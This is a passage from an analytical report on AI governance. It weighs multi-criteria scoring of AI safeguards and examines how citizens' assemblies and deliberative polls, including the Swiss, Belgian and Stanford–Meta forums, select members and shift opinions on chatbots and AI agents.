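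*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) extends the case to five clinical settings and adds fairness as a criterion. The accuracy-first system again wins only in the emergency department. If privacy and fairness have equal weights, accuracy needs a weight above about 0.67 for that system to win. This threshold is hard to interpret because nobody has said what a one-point difference in accuracy means. Many people would give accuracy most of the weight if it meant one more missed diagnosis in every ten patients, but few would if it meant one more in every 10,000.

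Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) ran a larger simulation, in which a medical institution chooses among ten diagnostic models based on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They applied five MCDA methods with four sets of weights. Such a simulation can show how much the choice of method matters, but not whether a hospital's doctors and patients would accept the result.

*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 44 civil society organisations, including think tanks and research institutes, conducted after the Paris AI summit. The organisations ranked ten measures, with 10 points for first place, 9 for second, and so on. Legally binding "red lines" against certain AI systems came first with an average of 7.25, followed by independent audits with 6.52. Regular summits came last with 3.16.

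A higher average score doesn't necessarily show stronger consensus, although Jeanmaire and colleagues interpret it that way. A measure that half the organisations put first and half put fifth would score 8, higher than anything in the survey. The ten averages add up to 48.8, but they would total 55 if every organisation had ranked every measure. Some organisations must have left measures out, so a low score may mean either that they ranked a measure low or that they didn't rank it. The survey was closer to a vote than to MCDA, because nobody scored the measures on separate criteria or said how much delay or cost they would accept.

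Stahl and colleagues' European Delphi study was closer in form to multi-criteria analysis, because it averaged three ratings, which gave each equal weight. But its panellists were experts, not parties to a decision.

None of these exercises on AI brought opposed stakeholders together to make a real decision. The hospital cases had no stakeholders, the civil society survey covered only one side of the dispute, and no government or company had committed to acting on the survey's result. A better trial would resemble the water plans. For example, a regulator could invite developers, safety groups and affected users to work out the details of an incident-reporting rule, and promise to review it after a year. It could also run an ordinary consultation on a similar rule and compare how many parties still supported each rule a year later.

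### False precision

The main objection to using MCDA on AI safeguards is that it makes guesses look like measurements. The regulator's totals were 64 for staged release and 60 for incident reporting, but nobody knows how much risk either safeguard removes. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

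Defenders of MCDA reply that sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties matter. The running example supports them up to a point. Outside testing scored only 40 for the regulator, against 64 for staged release, based on an estimate that testing removes 20% of the risk. If the regulator values each percentage point of risk as much as before, testing would score higher than staged release if it removed more than about 30%. In the Delphi example, a quarter of the panel put the figure at 40% or above. So a quarter of the experts believe something that would change the regulator's first choice, which comparing the two scores alone would not reveal, and the experiment with planted flaws would be well worth its cost.

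The choice between staged release and reporting is even closer. The two would tie if staged release removed 14.4% of the risk instead of 16%, or if its enforceability score were 40 instead of 50. They would also tie if it removed 15.2% of the risk and scored 45. An analyst who varied one number at a time would miss this last case. The regulator should treat the two options as equal and choose between them on other grounds.

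Danielson (2023) notes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs. Analysts can instead ask them only to rank the criteria, then consider every set of weights that fits the ranking. This gives a less definite answer, but it doesn't go beyond what the decision-makers said. Suppose the regulator says that harm reduction matters at least as much as enforceability, and enforceability at least as much as cost, given how much the options differ on each. Any of the three safeguards could then come first. Testing wins if harm reduction has all the weight, and reporting wins narrowly if the weights are equal. With the average of all the permitted weights, staged release wins with a score of 67.5, compared with 61 for testing and 39 for reporting.

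Decisions made without numbers also rest on guesses. A minister who instinctively chooses incident reporting over testing is assuming that testing wouldn't reduce harm enough to justify the delay, but nobody can see or challenge that assumption. The risk with MCDA is that people remember the ranking and forget the estimates behind it, as the headlines about alcohol and heroin showed.

Sensitivity analysis is weakest when nobody can say how wrong the estimates might be. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision-making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures. In the safeguard example, suppose testing might remove between 10% and 40% of the risk. A regulator who chose staged release would be 26 points worse off than with testing if the true figure were 40%, while one who chose testing would be 49 points worse off than with staged release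 if it were 10%. Staged release is therefore the safer choice for a regulator who has no idea where in that range the true figure lies. But someone still has to set the range, and there are no past cases to base it on for catastrophes that have never happened.

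## How does a deliberative mini-public work, and whom does it represent?

In the safeguard example, the safety group, the developer and the regulator supplied all the weights. The public would bear most of the harm from a bad decision, but nobody asked how many weeks of delay it would accept for a safer model. Most people have never thought about outside testing, so they would have to guess if a pollster asked them. A deliberative mini-public gives a few of them time to study and discuss the question before they answer.

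### Juries, conferences, polls and assemblies

Mini-publics vary a good deal in size, length and product. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives averages from the OECD's database of cases up to 2020:

| Type | People per panel | Days of meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | Joint recommendations |
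| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8, over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Survey results before and after discussion |

The Danish Board of Technology devised the consensus conference in the late 1980s to advise members of parliament on science and technology. Participants spend preparatory weekends learning about the topic and choosing, from a list, the experts they want to question (Escobar and Elstub, 2017, *Forms of Mini-publics*). Escobar and Elstub estimate that a citizens' jury costs £10,000 to £30,000 and a deliberative poll about £200,000.

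Deliberative polls are large because their organisers want to report percentages. With a truly random sample of 226 people, the share who support outside testing would usually be within about seven percentage points of the share in the whole population if everyone had the same discussions. With 40 people, the margin is about 15 points, so a vote of 23 to 17 would be weak evidence of which side the public would take. But a deliberative poll lasts less than two days on average, and its members write nothing together. A regulator that wants to know how much delay people would tolerate should probably run a deliberative poll, while one that wants a draft rule should convene a jury or an assembly.

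Organisers use these labels loosely. The OECD classified five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries or panels. Česnulaitytė suggests that British organisers came to prefer "assembly" partly because earlier citizens' juries had given "jury" a poor reputation. The 2025 Swiss citizens' assembly on AI brought 40 people together for four days, which makes it a jury by the OECD's averages.

### From the question to the final vote

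The commissioning body first sets the question, which affects how precise the answer can be. Among other topics, the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered a single constitutional amendment, the existing ban on abortion, while the Swiss assembly had the whole of AI to discuss. A committee of people with opposing views often oversees the process and checks that the briefing material and speakers are balanced.

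The organisers then invite a random sample of the population, usually sending 10,000 to 30,000 invitations, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). From the volunteers, they draw a panel that resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar traits.

Next, the members learn about the subject from experts and advocates. If the subject were testing by outside evaluators, they might hear from an evaluator who has found flaws a developer missed, and from a developer who thinks the delay from testing would do more harm than good. The members question these speakers and can sometimes ask to hear from others.

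Members then discuss what they have heard, mostly in small groups, because many people are reluctant to speak in front of a hundred others. A facilitator keeps talkative members from taking over. Organisers often plan the seating so that each table has a mix of backgrounds and opinions.

Members of a jury or an assembly draft recommendations and usually vote on them, and an assembly often publishes a minority report. A deliberative poll ends with a second survey instead.

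Members of mini-publics tend to agree on what they have drafted. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90% of members. The evidence and discussion may have brought members' views closer. But members can also reach agreement by editing a sentence until nobody objects, which can leave it committing nobody to anything. Stix and Maas saw the same weakness in incompletely theorised agreements.

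### Choosing from the people who say yes

The organisers of a mini-public can only invite people to take part, whereas a court can compel people to serve on a jury. Usually only 2% to 5% of those invited volunteer, and volunteers differ from everyone else. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a climate assembly in a place where 18% of people are not very concerned about climate change. Only 5% of the volunteers are similarly unconcerned, so a plain lottery among volunteers would give unconcerned people about five of 100 seats.

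Organisers therefore set quotas. In this example, between 16 and 20 seats must go to people who are not very concerned. If 1,000 people volunteer, the 50 in this group compete for at least 16 seats, so their average chance of selection is at least 32%, compared with less than 9% for the other 950. The organisers can't meet the quota and also give everyone the same chance.

Quotas on several traits can interact in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a panel of five might need exactly three people under 40 and exactly three women, while the 20 volunteers include only one woman under 40 and one older man. Because the two quotas add up to six and the panel has only five seats, at least one member must be a woman under 40, so the only young woman is certain to be chosen. Two young men and two older women must then fill the remaining seats, which leaves the older man with no chance.

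| Volunteer | Number who volunteer | Chance with exactly three women | Chance with two or three women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman under 40 | 1 | 100% | 30% |
| Man under 40 | 9 | 22% | 30% |
| Woman of 40 or over | 9 | 22% | 20% |
| Man of 40 or over | 1 | 0% | 20% |

No algorithm could improve on the chances in the third column, because every panel that meets the exact quotas includes the young woman and leaves out the older man. The organisers can mostly fix this by accepting either two or three women. The last column shows the chances under the lottery that raises the lowest chance as far as possible. Real quotas usually have some slack like this, but a volunteer with a rare combination of traits can still be almost certain of a seat.

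### Making the draw fairer

For years, organisers used algorithms that filled the panel one seat at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. These algorithms usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested one of them on data from ten real panels. For one panel, 404 people volunteered for 40 seats, so the average chance was 9.9%, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.11%. Volunteers with very low chances tended to have several traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers.

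The researchers' own algorithm, LEXIMIN, raised the lowest chance in that case to 4.7%. It looks for a lottery over valid panels that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A computer can't list every panel, because the number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates. When no other panel would help, the lottery is provably the fairest possible by this measure. A single random draw then picks the panel. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025 on Panelot, a free website that offers such algorithms.

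Volunteers can check their own chance of being selected. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits live to choose one. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them. Making these chances more equal gives people less reason to lie about their traits when they volunteer.

LEXIMIN spreads the probability over few panels, so whether one volunteer gets a seat can depend heavily on whether another does. To address this, *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes making every valid panel equally likely. In principle, an organiser could do this by drawing names from a hat and starting again whenever the panel broke a quota, but that would take far too long. Volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than with LEXIMIN. But when the researchers dropped one set of quotas,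 such as those on age, panels from their method were more likely to meet the missing quotas by luck. That is an advantage if organisers are worried about traits they haven't measured.

A fairly drawn assembly can become unrepresentative before its first meeting if some members drop out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States. Young people, racial minorities, people with little education and people without permanent housing dropped out at higher rates than others. Organisers can keep substitutes ready, and the paper's algorithm chooses those who are likely to restore the balance.

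### Who came to the Swiss assembly

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection of members. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people invited, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection to bring the group close to targets for age, sex, education and political position. When someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way.

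| Stage | People | University-educated | Left-leaning (0–3 out of 10) | Right-leaning (8–10 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available | 177 | 49.2% | 27.3% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 29.7% | 8.1% |

Graduates were more willing than others to volunteer, but the organisers' balancing reduced their share to 15 of the 40 members (37.5%). That is below their share of questionnaire respondents, which makes sense if graduates were also more likely to respond. The report does not give the share of graduates in the region's population, so readers can't tell whether 37.5% is about right or too low.

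Balancing was less effective for political position. Right-leaning people were less willing to give up two weekends, and the draw made up only part of the loss. However, only 37 members stated a position, and three of them were on the right. If four of the 37 had been on the right, their share would have been 10.8%, almost the same as among the people who answered the questionnaire. The share of left-leaning people rose slightly at each stage, but the difference between the first and last stages also amounts to only one or two people.

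The 6,266 people who never answered are a bigger problem than one missing conservative. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, and quotas on age or education would not bring such people in. The Equality by Lot blog post *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) gives this reason for doubting that quotas make up for an unrepresentative group of volunteers. A panel can have the right number of graduates and pensioners and still consist mostly of people who find AI interesting.

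The organisers' questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, and 37% were positive, 30% neutral and 31% negative. The organisers could have set targets for these attitudes too, at least so that the 40 members resembled the 734, but they set none. The members were also regular voters, and most of their households had enough money or more. People who seldom vote or who struggle to pay their bills may have been too few for their concerns to get much attention.

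### Four days and 20 proposals

The assembly met on two weekends in November 2025. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in deliberation and selection by lot, designed and ran the sessions. On the first day, the members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and met two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day, they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and sorted their concerns into eight categories. On the third day, they reduced these to five issues and formed a working group for each, and the groups set their objectives. On the fourth, the groups wrote proposals and everyone debated them, voting when they had to choose. The members approved the final wording as an editor changed it on a large screen.

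The members made 20 proposals according to the report, although its English version numbers only 19. The proposals include a federal office for AI, help for people who lose their jobs, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The members also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person.

Few of the proposals are specific enough to work as safeguards. The proposal closest to outside testing calls for legislation and an independent body to audit compliance with ethical criteria. It doesn't specify which systems the body would examine, whether it would do so before release, or what would happen to a system that failed. The proposal to label work made by humans is more concrete and includes the idea of a tamper-proof digital signature, but it would do nothing about dangerous capabilities. In the report's preamble, the members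 call for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions by itself, but none of the proposals would impose such limits.

The members may have been capable of more, but they spent much of their four days deciding which problems to discuss and had one day to write their proposals. Nobody gave them a set of options with estimated benefits and drawbacks. If the organisers had asked them to choose between outside testing, staged release and incident reporting, and had told them how much risk and delay to expect from each, they could have spent their time weighing the trade-off.

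One of the more specific proposals calls for lasting public funding of AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. EPFL's AI centre had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main speaker. This doesn't show that anyone pushed the idea. The members may have thought of EPFL simply because they were meeting there, and in an exit survey they rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends that a team at arm's length from the commissioning body run the process. Demoscan provided some of that distance, and more speakers from outside EPFL would have added to it. The report names no speakers from an AI company.

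### Who authorised forty people?

Supporters of selection by lot give several reasons why a few dozen people might be entitled to speak for millions. One is equality, since a cleaner and a company director have the same chance of being chosen in an ideal lottery. Another is that if the members resemble the public, their conclusions suggest what the public would think if it had time to study the question. A lottery also prevents anyone from choosing members for their opinions, but this protection depends on how members are recruited. In Ireland, an employee recruited seven assembly members through personal contacts, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations questioned whether it was biased.

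Members chosen by lot are also independent. Procaccia's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* compares them to legislators who have agreed not to seek another term and can therefore vote as they think right. But because members don't face an election, the public cannot punish them for a bad decision.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a government that made a mini-public's verdict binding would be asking other citizens to defer blindly to people who happened to be picked. Suppose 25 of 40 members conclude that outside testing is worth a ten-week delay. The members may have resembled the public when they arrived, but they have since heard evidence and arguments that the public hasn't, and some have changed their minds. A citizen who opposes the delay didn't choose the members, can't remove them, and can't tell whether she would have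 sided with the 25 or the 15.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). In her view, citizens can authorise a system of selection without authorising each person it selects. Criminal juries already work this way, since the law gives jurors their power even though nobody votes for them. The argument supports bodies that a parliament or a referendum has set up, such as the permanent citizens' council in East Belgium, but not the Swiss assembly, which a university convened on its own initiative.

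Some evidence also suggests that people would accept such a system. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites a 2021 survey in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, in which between 55% and 71% of people thought governments should have to carry out the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext exists partly to promote assemblies, though it did not run the survey. People may also support the idea of an assembly before knowing what it will recommend, but feel differently if it bans a product they use at work.

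The most convincing reply is to leave the decision with people whom the public can hold to account, or with the public itself. Ireland's assembly recommended repealing the ban on abortion, and voters then decided in a referendum. In Oregon, a small panel studies a proposed law before a vote and sends every household a summary of the arguments on both sides. Voters don't have to defer to the panel, because they can read its reasons and reject them. Lafont does not object to mini-publics that inform public debate in this way.

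Few countries will hold a referendum on how long a developer must wait before releasing a model. A regulator could still publish a panel's recommendation with the minority's arguments, then make the decision itself and defend it in parliament, so that responsibility would rest with someone critics could remove from office.

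## What happens to opinions about AI safeguards when citizens deliberate?

In October 2025, a Stanford University research group ran a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI Act with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The Act, passed in 2024, covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. At the time of the poll, the Act required risk and impact assessments, disclosure to consumers and a right of appeal, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the poll's topics, including AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems.

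Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans served as control groups and did not deliberate. The lab's summary gives no levels of support, and the size of the groups limits what the poll could detect. On a question that splits people evenly, support among the national participants would have to differ from support in their control group by about nine percentage points, or about 18 points for Colorado, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The poll could therefore miss a moderate change of mind among Coloradans, who live under the law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the legislature later based a narrower version of the law on a working group's bill. Support for the 2025 provisions would not automatically carry over to that version.

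### What moved in Meta's forums

The same Stanford lab had already run several deliberative polls with Meta, the company that owns Facebook. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should treat their users, and 1,108 others only answered the surveys. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report how both groups rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. These are some of the American results:

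| Proposal for AI chatbots | In favour before | In favour after | Change in average rating, minus the control group's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.60 |
| Use them if the user is told | 67.2% | 74.5% | 0.00 |
| Use them if the user is told and can delete them | 67.3% | 78.0% | +0.51 |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 67.7% | 70.6% | +0.23 |
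| Let users control how predictable the chatbot is | 66.5% | 75.2% | +0.41 |

Only the first and third changes in the last column are statistically significant. For the first proposal, the participants' average rating fell by 0.97 points, but the control group's fell by about 0.37 without deliberation. Deliberation might explain the remaining 0.60. More Americans favoured the proposal than opposed it at the start, but 51.8% opposed it at the end. The balance of opinion in Spain also reversed.

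The second proposal shows why the percentages can mislead. Support rose by seven points, but opposition also rose slightly, because fewer people answered "don't know" or chose the middle of the scale. The average rating hardly changed, and it changed by the same amount in the control group. Deliberation may have helped some people form an opinion, but it didn't make the group more supportive of the proposal on average.

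Deliberation can also weaken support for the strictest version of a safeguard. The share of the Americans who wanted chatbots to identify themselves as AI in every response fell from a third to 19%, while more people came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice when a user signs up. In Spain, support for a notice in every response fell from 22% to 6%. In both countries, opinion moved towards less frequent notices significantly more than in the control group.

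Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 measures in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Spain had the most significant differences, with 11, and the United States had the fewest, with four. Chance would produce about two per country. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged opinions are informative too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable where people listened to those arguments, though the surveys can't show how hard anyone thought about them.

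They also describe the participants as highly representative, which is harder to accept for Germany. Before deliberating, the German participants already differed significantly from the German controls on 13 of the 36 measures. For example, they were much less willing to let people use chatbots for romantic relationships. The organisers invited people at random from those who had expressed interest, but only 40% of the Germans they invited took part, and these may have been the more cautious ones. The initial differences also make it harder to interpret the largest German effect, which was on whether chatbots should take their information mainly from the user's national organisations. The participants' rating rose a full point more than the controls' did, but it had started 0.7 points lower, so most of the shift only closed that gap, as would be expected if the low starting rating was partly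 a fluke.

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They considered 19 proposals on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from the centre that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted to choose what an agent remembers about them rather than accept a default. After deliberating, fewer participants thought that proactive agents were intrusive, and more thought that agents made people creative.

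The participants also used AI more after the forum. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%, and there were similar rises in all four countries in 2023. Some of the warmer opinions may therefore come from using AI rather than from the discussions. People do learn from using it, but mostly about what it is good for. A few enjoyable conversations with a chatbot would not show them how often it leaks private data.

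### Who makes the final decision

In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, which Stanford again ran. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed how people should use agents and where agents were most valuable. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance.

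According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, people liked the idea of agents that adapt to their culture, but they wanted the agent to ask about their norms rather than guess from their location or language.

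Stanford and Meta describe these findings without saying how far opinions moved. The 2023 results suggest that people may have held much the same preferences before deliberating. Before that forum, at least two-thirds of participants in every country accepted the use of past conversations if the user was told. So when a company reports that citizens want transparency and control after deliberating, the deliberation may have added little to what an ordinary survey would have found. Deliberation adds more on questions where people hold their first answer weakly, such as how often a chatbot should identify itself.

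A Belgian panel reached a similar view of human control through a different process. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, the government brought together 60 people for three weekends. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies. They gave extra places to people under 26, many of whom were about to vote in their first European election. Only three members dropped out.

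The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. They wanted a general vision instead of detailed recommendations because they expected technical details to become outdated quickly. The members tried 15 AI applications before the experts spoke, and chose the themes themselves.

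The members wrote nine messages and approved all of them almost unanimously. In medicine, they wanted a human to make the final decision, because a person can be held accountable for mistakes. In defence, they could accept a machine's decision if humans controlled the data behind it and remained responsible for the outcome. A doctor who makes the final decision can stop a bad one, whereas an officer who controls only the data finds out about it afterwards. The members may have had good reasons for accepting less control over a weapon than over a diagnosis, but they don't explain them in their report.

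The near-unanimity is less impressive given the wording. One message, that AI must help people without replacing them, is something a trade union and an AI company could both sign. Members were more hesitant about the message on the economy, and one doubted whether the panel knew enough to include it. Members also wanted more action on deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. In a statement on the Press Club website, the presidency said that these concerns did not feature sufficiently in EU policy. The panel's main product was a jointly written text, which records the members' final views but not which of them changed their minds.

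### Learning or going along with the group

If opinions do change, people may have learned something or may simply have followed the group. Neither a shift in the average nor a narrower spread of answers shows which happened. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose comparing who agrees with whom before and after deliberation.

Suppose four people rate their support for outside testing at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each of them moves halfway to the average, they end up at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, still in the same order. If they instead finish at 4.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 5.5, the average and the spread are the same, but the person who was second from the bottom is now the strongest supporter. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing. They see the first pattern as consistent with conformity and the second as a sign that people have reconsidered the question.

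They measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which is the share of all possible pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. In the first case no pair swaps, so tau is 1. In the second, three of the six pairs swap, so tau is 0.

In the 2023 chatbot forum, the median tau was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for controls, and it was lower for participants on 41 of the 44 questions. In an earlier Meta forum on safety in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, it was lower for participants on 69 of 71 questions. The effect is consistent but small. In the 2023 forum, about 34% of pairs swapped places among those who deliberated, compared with about 31% in the control group, where the swaps happened merely because people answered the same question twice.

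Reshuffling does not prove learning either, because tired or confused people who answer at random would also change places. Goyal and colleagues also compare people across the whole forum, although each discussion took place in a room of roughly 5 to 12 people. Someone who rates outside testing at 4 might drift up to 7 in a room of enthusiasts, while someone who starts at 6 drifts down to 3 in a room of sceptics. They would have swapped places just by going along with the people around them. Calculating tau separately within each room would help to rule this out.

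Changes in disagreement provide some further evidence against simple conformity, since disagreement would shrink if everyone drifted towards the average. In the virtual-worlds forum, disagreement grew among participants on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two among controls. In the chatbot forum, it grew on only four of the 44 questions, so the evidence is weaker for the forum that was about AI.

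Goyal and colleagues also analysed what people said in a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, on political reform, climate and the economy. Language models rated 6,232 statements from 116 groups on a scale from 0 (opposed to a proposal) to 2 (supportive). Opinion shifted further in favour of a proposal in groups whose statements were more supportive of it. A one-point rise in support went with a rise of 1.6 points in the group's average opinion, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing on that proposal, the rise was 1.2 points.

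People might follow a supportive room because they were persuaded or because they wanted to fit in. This tendency was stronger in rooms where speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, which conformity alone would not predict. Whether the arguments were new made no detectable difference. The event had no control group, and the models rated whether speakers gave examples, not whether the examples were true, so a false story about a dangerous chatbot could have scored well.

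Organisers could get closer to an answer by also asking factual questions, such as what outside evaluators can detect with limited access to a model. If the people who changed their minds about testing were mainly those whose factual answers improved, learning would be the more likely explanation. Participants in the 2024 forum came to understand some facts about AI better, but they still found technical matters difficult, including models' tendency to make things up.

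### Why some groups grow more extreme

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when like-minded people deliberate, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. One reason is that they hear many arguments for that view and few against it. Another is that people who want the group's approval adjust their position once they see where the others stand.

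Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested how deliberation changes opinions in Colorado. They had 63 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups for each city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. The opinions people gave anonymously also shifted, so they were not just saying what their group wanted to hear.

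James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll and directs the Stanford lab, has found the opposite. In 2019, he and his colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss five divisive issues over a long weekend. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), they report that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on policy and felt more warmly towards each other, compared with a control group. Fishkin has an obvious interest in the method's success, but the wider evidence doesn't support Sunstein either. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers that found a roughly even split between increases and decreases in polarisation.

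The design of the discussions probably explains much of the difference. In a deliberative poll, organisers assign people to rooms at random, so most rooms have a mix of opinions. Everyone receives the arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with opposing views answer questions. On Stanford's online platform, an automated moderator limits each turn to 45 seconds and encourages quiet people to speak. At the end, people give their opinions privately.

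The Colorado groups differed from Fishkin's in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most. A Finnish experiment by Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested one of these features separately. All its groups were like-minded, but some talked freely while others had a facilitator and rules for discussion. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the groups with rules. A facilitator and good rules may keep even a one-sided group from becoming more extreme, though this was a single experiment on the status of the Swedish language in Finland.

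The risk that deliberation will push opinions about AI safeguards further apart is greatest when people choose whom they deliberate with. If a safety group consulted its members about outside testing and a developer consulted its staff, the two groups might end up disagreeing more than before. A mini-public avoids this only if people with different views of AI take part.

### Agreeing on the order of the options

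Deliberation can make people easier to govern even if they still disagree afterward. In the committee of three described earlier, a majority cycle arose because the developer's ally did not see the safeguards as a scale from light to strict. Deliberation could remove such cycles by giving people a shared understanding of how the options relate.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. A ranking is single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that preference falls on either side of the favourite. For each issue in a set of deliberative polls, the researchers looked for the left-to-right ordering that fitted the largest share of participants, then checked whether that share rose after deliberation.

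In the committee, the line from incident reporting through staged release to outside testing fits everyone except the developer's ally, so the score is two out of three. If the ally moved staged release up to second place, the score would be three out of three and the cycle would disappear, although the three members would still have different favourites.

List and colleagues found that preferences moved closer to a shared ordering. The effect was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally come to agree more on which option was best, so growing agreement does not explain the effect. This is the same kind of result as Dryzek and Niemeyer's shared view of what a dispute is about, but measured across many more people.

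The score is easy to misread when there are few options. With three, it can't fall below two-thirds, because at least one option must be ranked last by no more than a third of the people, and that option can go in the middle of the line. A score of 70% is therefore close to the minimum. The regulator should also check the rankings themselves for cycles, since there may be none even when the score is low.

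Detailed AI safeguards seem like a promising case, because few people have thought about the difference between outside testing and staged release. The chatbot forum almost tested this. Its four options for how often a chatbot should identify itself have a natural order, from every response to never, but participants each chose only one, so the results don't show how they ranked the rest. Future organisers could ask participants to rank all the options before and after deliberation.

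### Support without a price

The people who write the questions also limit what a deliberative poll can show. The proposals in the chatbot forum covered consent, personal data, offensive answers and relationships, but not whether outsiders should test a chatbot before its release, so the answers don't show what participants thought of that safeguard. The Belgian organisers avoided this problem by letting members choose their own themes, but the resulting messages were too general to compare one safeguard with another.

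Changes in opinion may also fade. Stanford gives its second survey after the final session, when the arguments are fresh and people have spent hours with strangers who took them seriously. Fishkin and colleagues went back to the American voters from 2019 about a year later and found that their voting still differed from the control group's. That suggests a weekend of deliberation can have a lasting effect on how people engage with politics, but it doesn't show that opinions about a technical safeguard would last as long, particularly when the technology changes so quickly. Repeating the chatbot survey after six months, with the same participants and controls, would be a cheap way to check.

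The most serious limit for a regulator is that people can support a safeguard without giving anything up for it. In the chatbot forum, the briefing material described the drawbacks of each proposal, but participants rated the proposals one at a time. Afterwards, 70.6% of the Americans wanted chatbots to use people's online activity with permission, and 64.6% wanted chatbots to prioritise standard responses that don't rely on user data, so at least 35% supported both. These participants may have wanted standard responses by default and personalised ones on request, but the ratings don't show which they would choose if a company could offer only one.

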